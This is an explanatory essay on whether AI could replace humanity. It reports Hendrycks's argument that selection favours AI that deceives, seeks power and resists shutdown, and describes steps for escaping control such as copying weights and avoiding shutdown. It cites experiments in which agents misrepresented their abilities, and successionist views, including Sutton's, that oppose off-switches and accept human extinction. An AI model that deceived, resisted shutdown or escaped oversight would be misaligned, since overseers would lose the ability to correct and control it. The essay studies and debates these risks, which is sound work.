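# Could AI Replace Humanity in the Long Run, and Should Policy Plan for It?

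## What replacement would mean, and where the idea came from

The idea that AI will replace humanity is that, as AI improves and spreads, it will either take over from humans in deciding what happens on Earth or survive in their place. Writers, mathematicians and engineers have proposed versions of this idea since the 1860s. The earliest of them later said he had been joking, but most meant it as a warning, and a few looked forward to it.

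Whether AI could replace humanity is a separate question from whether governments should let that possibility shape what they do now. A government might think replacement unlikely and still pay for precautions, as a household insures against fire. It might also think replacement probable by 2700 and conclude that nothing it does today will make any difference.

### Four outcomes under one word

"Replacement" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

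*Displacement* means that AI becomes the main force shaping the future, while people may still be alive and could live well or badly. For example, humans decide almost everything that matters in a dog's life, yet dogs are numerous. So even a convincing argument that AI will come to run economies and governments does not show that people will die out.

In another outcome, the human population shrinks over generations while the population of machines grows. This could happen just because people have too few children, without anyone being killed. But a shrinking population can keep its power, as the Japanese have kept control of their government even though Japan's population has fallen every year for more than a decade.

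*Extinction* is the death of all human beings. It does not require AI to be in charge of anything. If a terrorist used an AI system to help design a virus that killed everyone, the power stations would stop, the computers would stop soon after, and nothing would take humanity's place.

*Merger* is the idea that people will combine with machines or be copied into them, so that humanity changes form instead of being replaced by something outside it. If everyone copied their mind into a computer and their bodies then died, observers who count the copies as people would say that humanity had survived, while others would say it was extinct. Even an accurate forecast of merger would not settle which of them was right.

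The remedies differ too. Ownership and voting rules bear on displacement, and they would do nothing to stop a virus.

### The kind of AI the arguments assume

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, about as well as a capable person, unlike a chess program, which can do only one thing. Some writers require the level of an ordinary adult and others that of a leading professional, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may only disagree about what the term means. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all fields, including those that matter in a contest for power, such as persuasion and strategy.

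*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A company might train a system to raise its customer ratings, and the system might learn to request ratings only from customers who are already happy. The system would then meet its target without serving the company's purpose. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the underlying difficulty in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). He conceded that a machine does only what people order it to do, but said that people who give an order need not know what its consequences will be. He compared them to a gardener, who can grow a plant from a seed without understanding germination.

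AI could displace people without being superintelligent or misaligned. Obedient systems of roughly human ability could do it if they were cheap enough and people kept handing them decisions. Most arguments that AI could cause human extinction assume a system that is both far more capable than people and pursuing the wrong goals.

### Policy horizons

A *policy horizon* is how many years ahead a government or institution looks when it weighs the effects of a decision. Most policy horizons are short. An American president serves a four-year term, and a British parliament lasts at most five years. Budgets usually cover one year, and the official projections behind them in the United States cover about ten. Climate policy has the longest horizon of the large areas of government. Scientists and diplomats discuss limits on warming up to 2100, but governments act mainly through targets for 2030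 or 2050.

Some arguments about AI look much further ahead than that. Turing thought that if machines were ever to overtake people, it would almost certainly be "within the next millennium". A thousand years is two hundred full British parliaments, and about thirteen times the span from 2026 to 2100. The computer designer Danny Hillis thought neglecting the far future was a failing in itself. Bill Joy (2000) recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* that Hillis started a foundation to build a clock that would run for 10,000 years, to draw attention to society's short attention span.

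Other authors expected machines to match or overtake people within decades, and climate policy already plans that far ahead. An objection to planning for remote centuries therefore doesn't apply to their claims, though the claims may be wrong for other reasons.

### From Butler to Hawking

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, where he was then living. *Darwin Among the Machines* treated machines as a new kingdom of life, alongside the animals and plants. Butler argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. He wrote that the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also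 giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to serve machines as intellect had served humans. He concluded that humanity was building its own successor "in the supremacy of the earth".

Butler meant that machines would displace man. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off than in his present wild state. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they depended on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. That protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he thought it was in people's interest to give them that ability.

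Butler's letter ends by proposing that every machine be destroyed at once. He added that if this was impossible, humanity's servitude to machines had already begun. Although the tone is comic, the letter makes a serious point that the last chance to act effectively may come long before the outcome itself.

Butler enlarged the letter in 1865 and built on it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose imaginary people destroyed most of their machinery long ago. A treatise in the novel defends this by extrapolation, arguing that machines have advanced enormously in a thousand years and the world may last another twenty million, so it would be safer to stop them early. Butler wrote in a later preface that the book also incorporated a second newspaper article, which had looked at machines from a different point of view.

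It is doubtful how much of this Butler believed. In a letter to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project), he called the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He said he had developed it for fun and put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd proposition can become with a little ingenuity and distortion. He was apologising because he feared he had offended Darwin, so he may have overstated his distance from the idea, and an argument can also be better than its author thinks. Still, his warning about plausible absurdities applies to his own argument about machines. His comparison between machines and species supports his conclusion only if machines come to vary, multiply and compete as species do.

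Turing cited *Erewhon*. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he argued that if a brain is a sort of machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, then a large enough computer with the right program can imitate it. He said such a computer might think more intelligently than its makers. Even if people kept control, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He compared this to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought the danger from machines was much closer. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) also quotes another talk from about the same year, in which Turing went further and said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described.

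This too is displacement. Neither passage mentions human deaths or a falling population. Read together, the talks also explain Turing's long time span. He thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", so the thousand years reflect his doubt about when, or whether, the overtaking would begin.

Some readers took Turing's remarks as gentle humour, and others as the recklessness of a Frankenstein. Gonçalves reads them as satire with a serious purpose. On this reading, Turing believed that thinking machines were possible, and he was mocking intellectuals who would give up independent thought to keep power. Machines would turn these intellectuals' work into routine and so help to spread power more widely. If Gonçalves is right, Turing was at least partly looking forward to the change, and citing him only as an early alarmist leaves out an important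 part of what he meant.

The day after his book *March of the Machines* came out, Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, summarised its case for a university newspaper in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued in earnest that people dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, and that machines will become more intelligent than people. He also argued that nobody would be able to switch the machines off, because a country that shut down its automated defences would be vulnerable to its enemies, and the internet was already too large, and people too dependent on it, to shut down. He told readers to expect slavery, human farms and perhaps life as pets.

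All of those fates are forms of displacement, much crueller than Butler's. But Warwick also compared humanity to the dinosaurs, which had their moment of glory and departed, and this suggests extinction. The article doesn't explain how displacement would lead to extinction, even though a farmer who lives off his animals has good reason to keep the herd going.

*In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, was broadly sympathetic but found two weaknesses in the central argument. Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, so it is close to a tautology to say that the more intelligent party will dominate. He also compared a machine with an unaided human brain. Andrew wrote that the contest to consider is between a breakaway group of machines and people who have other machines on their side, which makes a takeover look less likely. This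 reply holds only as long as enough of the machines keep working for people, and misalignment puts that in doubt.

According to the bookseller's description of *March of the Machines* (1997), Warwick also called for an urgent anti-proliferation treaty and suggested that robots could match human intelligence in ten years. No robot had done so by 2007. By 2001 he was promoting a different remedy. BCS Edinburgh (2001), a branch of the British Computer Society, announced a talk in which he would discuss physically linking people to machines so that people could stay in control. He had received a silicon chip implant in 1998.

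Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed all four outcomes in a single essay, drawing mostly on other people's ideas. He took merger from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who foresaw people becoming one with robotic technology and gaining near immortality. For displacement, he quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and whose reasoning Joy reluctantly thought had some merit. In the quoted passage, machines gain power without seizing it or being deliberately given it, because people let them make more and more decisions to get better results. Eventually the system grows too complex for people to run, and switching it off would amount to suicide.

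Kaczynski also described a future in which a small human elite controls the machines. Since the elite would no longer need anyone else's labour, it might kill the rest of humanity, or lower the birth rate until they died out. The few humans left would still hold power. Joy took his extinction scenario from a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he read as expecting robots to succeed a doomed humanity. The Futurist (1999) drew a different picture from the same book, in which people live on in comfort, like animals in a nature preserve.

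Joy himself feared extinction, because robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make an intelligent robot possible, and he thought a robot species would be only a small step further. But many of the dangers he described do not involve intelligent machines. An engineered plague, or tiny replicators that escaped from a laboratory and consumed the biosphere, would end humanity without replacing it. Joy also cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent, but that figure covers more than AI, so it is not the probability that machines will take over.

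Joy found no reassurance in the idea of merging with machines, because he doubted that a person downloaded into one would still be that person, or human at all. He proposed "relinquishment", in which societies would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that robotics would be harder to police, because companies were developing it for commercial use and inspectors would need access to those companies.

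In a BBC interview that aired on 2 December 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (AFP, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race*, 2014). He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and "would be superseded". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the technology he used to communicate, which involved a basic form of AI, and he granted that such primitive AI had been very useful. Royston Ingram, who reported the exchange for Imperial College London, added that many academics took a less pessimistic view.

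Hawking's phrase about the end of the human race suggests extinction, but his word "superseded", which Turing had used of the pig and the rat, fits displacement better. Hawking's reasoning supports only displacement, because falling behind a faster competitor does not by itself kill anyone. To argue for extinction, one would also have to show that the competitor takes something people need to live, such as land, energy or food.

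## The view that competition will favour AI over people

Hawking thought people would lose to AI because they evolve too slowly to compete. He did not explain why AI systems, which people build and pay for, would compete with people. Most researchers who have tried to explain this start from evolution. They argue that people will keep and copy some AI systems more than others, that the most successful systems will not be the ones that serve people best, and that people will lose ground to these systems.

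### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people who build superintelligent AI to gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas and humans split about 10 million years ago. Gorillas are still much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on human decisions, such as how much forest to clear. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" and asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

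The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that people and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the total mass of mammals. They attribute this dominance to intelligence, especially people's ability to think and plan in groups, since humans are neither very strong nor very fast.

The history of gorillas shows that a more capable species can end up deciding the fate of a less capable one without planning to. But it is a single case, and gorillas had no part in making humans, whereas developers train AI systems to be helpful, test them before release, and choose which ones to develop further. Humans also inherited their desire for territory and status from ancestors who competed for both, and a newly built AI system has no such ancestors.

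The comparison with gorillas is even less informative about survival. Gorillas are endangered but still exist, whereas humans drove several very large species to extinction in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago (Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, 2026). So even if people came to depend on AI as gorillas depend on people, nobody could tell from the comparison how many people would be left.

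### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will give AI systems an evolutionary history after all. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
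- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions mentions genes. Hendrycks points out that the same is true of the Price equation, the standard formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the change caused by some variants leaving more copies than others. The second is the change caused by copies differing from their originals.

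An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. Suppose half the AI agents in use are easy to switch off and half are hard to switch off. Over a year, each easy one leaves 1.0 copies on average and each hard one leaves 1.2. The share of hard ones then rises from 50 percent to 1.2/2.2, or about 54.5 percent. The copies are exact, so the whole change comes from the first term. The share rises even though nobody in this example wants agents that are hard to switch off, and the agents themselves need not want anything.

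Hendrycks thinks AI development will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many AI systems, because an army, a bank and a household need different things, and several systems working together tend to make fewer mistakes than one. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers modify existing models, imitate their rivals' models, and reuse data and designs even when they start from scratch. Companies will copy the systems that work well and drop the others.

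Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI systems that deceive, seek power and preserve themselves, even if no designer asks for these traits. Systems that merely appear useful would spread along with those that are. Systems that a company has woven into its daily operations are harder to remove, so more of them will still be running years later. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will sometimes make more money.

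Hendrycks calls such behaviour "selfish", meaning that it spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a worker's job often behaves selfishly, though it may be doing exactly what its owner bought it for. The claim that selfish AI will spread is therefore partly true by definition, as Warwick's claim about intelligence and dominance was. The claim about deception and the pursuit of power, however, needs evidence.

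Competition also explains why people would go along with this. At first, managers check an AI system's work carefully. After months without a correction, they stop checking to save money. They then give the system vaguer tasks and more authority, such as access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses loses business to competitors that don't. Hendrycks gives a military example, in which leaders who believe they are certain to lose a war without autonomous weapons may well accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of them. If both sides reason like this and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19 percent.

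Hendrycks compares older AI with newer AI as evidence that competition already works against safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Its successors learned for themselves and were much harder to understand, but developers accepted this because the newer systems could do far more. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems seek power.

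Another of his examples, the web browser, can support either side. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer and made some websites depend on it, which gave the browser something like the self-preservation Hendrycks fears. This kept it in use for years, but users found it slow and unsafe and switched to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. However, a future AI system might be able to plan or argue for its own survival, which Internet Explorer could not do.

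So far the competition is mostly between AI systems. The title of Hendrycks's paper refers to a second contest, between AI systems and people, and he takes automation as a sign that AI is winning it. He expects AI systems to think much faster than people and to become better at practically everything. A computer that thought a million times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. AI systems can also make exact copies of themselves, while a human child takes about twenty years to raise and educate.

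Evolution has produced kindness as well as cruelty, so Hendrycks considers whether it might make AI systems kind to people. Animals often help others that can return the favour, but people would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to each other than to people. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems might do better still without people in it. He therefore expects AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

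Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is certain, and he proposes several measures against it, none of which he considers sufficient alone. Developers could give AI systems goals that reflect many moral views, by having a system simulate a parliament in which each view gets delegates. They could add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and inspect systems' inner workings for signs of deception. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems, with human help, band together to restrain any one that tries to take over. This would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if the systems joined forces against people. Finally, he says countries and companies could weaken the competition itself, though this would take unprecedented coordination.

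### How long a faster-growing population takes to overtake

A small advantage is enough for selection if it lasts long enough. Suppose one population grows by 10 percent a year and another by 12 percent, and the faster one starts at 1 percent of the total. At the start, the slower population is 99 times as large. Each year the faster one gains on it by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.018, so the two are equal after t years, where

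(1.12/1.10)^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255.

If the faster population grows by 50 percent a year, the yearly factor is about 1.36, and that population reaches half the total in about 15 years. The starting share matters less. Starting at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent lengthens the two periods to about 383 and 22 years. Whether AI could overtake people within a lifetime therefore depends much more on the difference in growth rates than on how common AI is today.

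The slower-growing population becomes about 36 billion times as large during the 255 years in which its share falls from 99 percent to 50 percent. No human population could grow that much, so rates like these make more sense for wealth or computing power than for people. But a population's share can also fall while its size stays the same. If there are 80 million machines and their number increases by 12 percent a year while the number of people stays at 8 billion, machines will outnumber people after about 41 years.

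A falling share therefore does not by itself lead to extinction, or even to a smaller population. It could if both populations depended on a resource in fixed supply, such as farmland, because one side could then get more only if the other got less. The example also assumes that growth rates stay the same for decades and that nobody reacts, but people who saw machines gaining on them might well slow the machines' growth.

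### Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Wild animals tend to be selfish because nobody chooses which ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only from the narrower, blind kind.

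Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how accurately copies reproduce their originals and whether change comes in small steps. They think the most important respect is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change, so they make large leaps and sometimes start afresh. Engineers also borrow ideas from competitors, so a design can descend from several lines at once. The Price equation applies in the same way to wolves and poodles, because it counts copies regardless of who or what determined their number.

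On this view, people currently select AI systems for the traits they want, much as they breed domestic animals. Companies decide which models to build and release, and customers mostly want helpful, obedient ones. A model that deceives its users or resists instructions is likely to be retrained or withdrawn, so deception should be a disadvantage.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous if people wanted it to be. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could develop AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control over which ones it copied.

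A clever enough AI system might work out which traits its breeders wanted and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need many generations of AI systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without designers noticing and correcting the trend.

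Their point about circularity is weaker than it looks. Selection explains how a rare trait becomes common, not where the first unusual individual comes from, and Hendrycks assumes only that a few systems in a large population happen to be better at hiding undesirable behaviour. The point about correction is stronger, because developers do change their models between releases, but it depends on their being able to tell a well-behaved system from one that behaves well only during tests.

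### When people stop doing the breeding

The comparison with domestic animals holds only as long as people decide which AI systems get copied. Domestic animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power.

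People could also give up the role of breeder voluntarily, by letting AI systems design their successors. Boudry and Friederich expect that such systems would plan their own development, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But domestication is reassuring because people do the choosing, and in this case an AI system would choose. Whether the results suited people would depend on whether that system's goals did, which is the problem of misalignment. Boudry and Friederich observe that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was not producing GPT-5 by itself. That example becomes less reassuring as companies give AI more of the work of building AI.

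The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made the case for concern in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They argue that current trends may soon produce "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the standard.

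Ecosystem selection has a small-scale precedent. In Tierra, a simulation that Boudry describes, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Over many generations they produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites, without anyone designing them. The programs remained inside the simulation, but they show that computer code can evolve selfish behaviour when people leave it to reproduce.

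In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that the comparison with livestock fails. Farmers select animals for traits such as milk production and fur colour, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people can control other species because they are more intelligent. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power, but it is less convincing about agents that act in the world, since a chess program can only choose moves in a game.

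Müller and colleagues also object that nobody has overall control of the breeding. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and change those models. A company may select for docility, while later users select for getting past filters or holding people's attention. Boudry answers that farmers have always bred animals without central control, and that a criminal who develops a harmful AI system is still a breeder. He is right that this isn't blind selection. But the difference may not matter much to a government deciding what to do, because harmful systems would spread either way.

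The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from AI systems' ability to adopt features from unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing makes AI development less like natural selection. Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, compares it to the way bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from distant lineages, without waiting for the right mutation. He reports Müller and colleagues' suggestion that a language model could predict what it needed to survive, then find the code and add it. This process would be less Darwinian than ordinary evolution, and possibly faster and more dangerous.

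Müller and colleagues want people to keep control over the reproduction of AI systems. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicised their work, this control must be centralised and "absolute and complete" because partial control may backfire. Just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, a partly effective attempt to delete AI systems would leave those best at escaping deletion. Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might otherwise "replace or at least dominate humans", though replacement and domination are very different outcomes.

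Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI agents, but he thinks some will probably get loose one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He doesn't expect this to end humanity. Computer viruses have been around for decades, and some of them change their own code, yet defenders have kept up. People would also have obedient AI systems to help them hunt down the feral ones, which is close to Andrew's reply to Warwick. Boudry's defence depends on those helpers being capable and trustworthy, so domestication would have to keep working for most AI systems after it has failed for some.

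To survive without human help, an AI system would have to obtain a copy of its own weights, find computers to run on, pay for them and avoid being shut down. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests AI models on steps like these in controlled conditions. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models went from failing most of the tasks to completing many of them. The institute cautioned that success in the tests doesn't show a model could manage the whole process in the real world, where it would also have to get past security measures and escape notice.

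### Evolution in experiments with AI agents

Until recently this debate relied mainly on comparisons with animals and older technologies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents compete. The 20 agents all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, using a modified version of a successful agent's prompt.

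All agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for each token they produced. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) An agent that wrote out its working in 309 tokens, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round in the second market and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The agents didn't know the rules and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan their answers to suit the rules.

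| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where mistakes cost money | 37% | 94% |
| Accuracy where tokens cost money | 37% | 10% |
| Tokens used where tokens cost money | 309 | 160 |

Where tokens cost money, accuracy collapsed, although the rules did not reward wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. By the end, the surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In 8 of the 10 runs of this market, all the final agents descended from one original agent.

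Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the prompts may itself have favoured careful work. Some of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes may therefore have come from the rewriting. The collapse in the other market is also more striking, because selection there had to overcome any such tendency.

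The experiment supports Hendrycks on one important point, that a market can produce a harmful trait that nobody chose and no agent pursued. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, because agents became reliable when mistakes cost them money. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether buyers can recognise bad work and refuse to pay for it, and Pilgrim and colleagues note that in many fields nobody checks the work. However, their agents became useless rather than power-hungry, and the study used only one model and a very artificial task.

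Pilgrim and colleagues also describe experiments that come closer to the traits Hendrycks fears. In one, by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents rewrote their own instructions while competing for contracts. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In another, by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), agents spent ten generations playing a game about giving. Agents built on one model became more generous, while those built on another became less so. Selection evidently doesn't push all AI systems towards selfishness. But these agents were generous to one another, which Hendrycks expects, and the game did not test how they would treat people.

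### Humans and AI as a single evolutionary unit

The arguments so far treat people and AI as separate populations. Some biologists think the two might instead become parts of a larger whole. Organisms that used to live and reproduce separately have several times combined into a larger one, which is how single cells became animals. After such an event, which biologists call a major transition, natural selection acts mainly on the whole rather than on its parts.

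Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual as they come to depend on each other more. They call the idea speculative. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), which announced their paper, lists social influence, feedback loops and people's growing dependence on AI systems as early signs. These signs show that people and AI influence each other, as people and television also do, but a new evolutionary individual would form only if groups of people together with their AI systems reproduced and competed as units.

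*Cognition spaces* (2026) considers a similar possibility, in which selection acts on pairs of one person and one AI system. The pressures that shaped these pairs might become increasingly hard to understand in terms of human values. This could be a form of merger, though survival on these terms might not be worth much to the people involved. According to the announcement of Rainey and Hochberg's paper on the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy. A cell in an animal's body, for example, is well fed and protected but no longer autonomous.

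Hendrycks gives a reason to doubt that such partnerships would last. He grants that mixed groups of people and AI may do best at first, because people notice things AI misses. But he thinks that once AI systems are better at everything, groups without people will do better, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its verdicts. If he is right, the partnership would last only while people contributed something AI could not supply more cheaply, or kept the power to insist on being included.

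## The view that AI would be a fitting successor

Hendrycks wants to prevent a future in which AI systems leave people out. Others expect much the same future but think humanity should accept it, or even be proud of it. Journalists and critics call this view *successionism*, because its supporters see AI as humanity's heir. Some successionists mean only that AI would displace humanity, and assume that people will live on somewhere. Others say they could accept extinction, and many don't make clear which they mean.

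### Machines as descendants

Hans Moravec, whose predictions alarmed Joy, described intelligent machines as the children of human minds in *Mind Children* (1988). People already pass on a great deal through culture as well as genes, and Moravec expected machines to inherit only the culture. He thought people would live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away like aged parents, and that very little need be lost when they did. The comparison makes extinction sound like an ordinary change of generations, but parents normally die of old age, whereas machines might cause human extinction by taking the resources people need to live.

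The best-known successionist among AI researchers is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
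2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. His last step is close to Warwick's claim that the most intelligent party dominates. This step is the easiest to doubt, since professors do not generally have more power than presidents. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good.

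Sutton bases his case for welcoming AI successors on the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things reproduce without understanding how they work, so people can have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they build and can change it faster and in more ways than reproduction allows, and the AI systems they design will go on to design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of beginning this new stage. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in Los Angeles in February 2026, he said people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

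Sutton's contrast between design and reproduction doesn't fit present AI very well. Developers of large models are still in the position of Turing's gardener and have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Sutton may be right about later systems. He told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents were several decades away, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

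Sutton's view covers extinction as well as displacement. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said in an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), adding that the light of humanity could go on "without meat humans". In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. He also compared AI systems to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents can manage without one partly because a badly behaved child can't do much harm and an adult who breaks the law faces far stronger police and courts, but a superintelligent system might face nothing stronger than itself.

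Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but not his attitude. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them just because they were family. When Sutton said that he was open to change because the present state of the world was "pretty bad", Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution had also been a change, and that he would want to know what kind of change he was accepting. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, by giving it sound values without planning its whole life. When Sutton asked whether any values were universal, Patel said he didn't think so, but that people still manage to teach their children honesty.

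### The view in the technology industry

The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in the 1970s by using it in his case against the way people treat animals. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this account, from Business Insider, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). A second-hand report of a party conversation is weak evidence of what Page believes now or how he would defend it.

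*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a loose, mostly online movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. On its website, the movement declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". This expresses indifference about who inherits the future, but gives no reason to think AI would be a better successor. People who use the label may not share this indifference, and may simply want faster growth.

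Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcast host, thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He presented the idea at a symposium in San Francisco in 2025. In Wired's report on the event, he says the subject was the "posthuman transition", not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

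Faggella's successor, as he defines it, is hard to object to, because an AI qualifies only if people would gladly prefer it. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such an AI and whether people could recognise it before they gave it power, since a clever AI that didn't qualify would also try to seem wise.

Musk now talks more like Page. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A *bootloader* is a very small program that a computer needs to start, after which larger programs take over. In 2019 he explained the comparison by saying that AI could not have started without people, as the Russian site Ferra.ru reported. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be such a bootloader, in a post that the Bulgarian newspaper Труд reproduced. On 5 October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to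 the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

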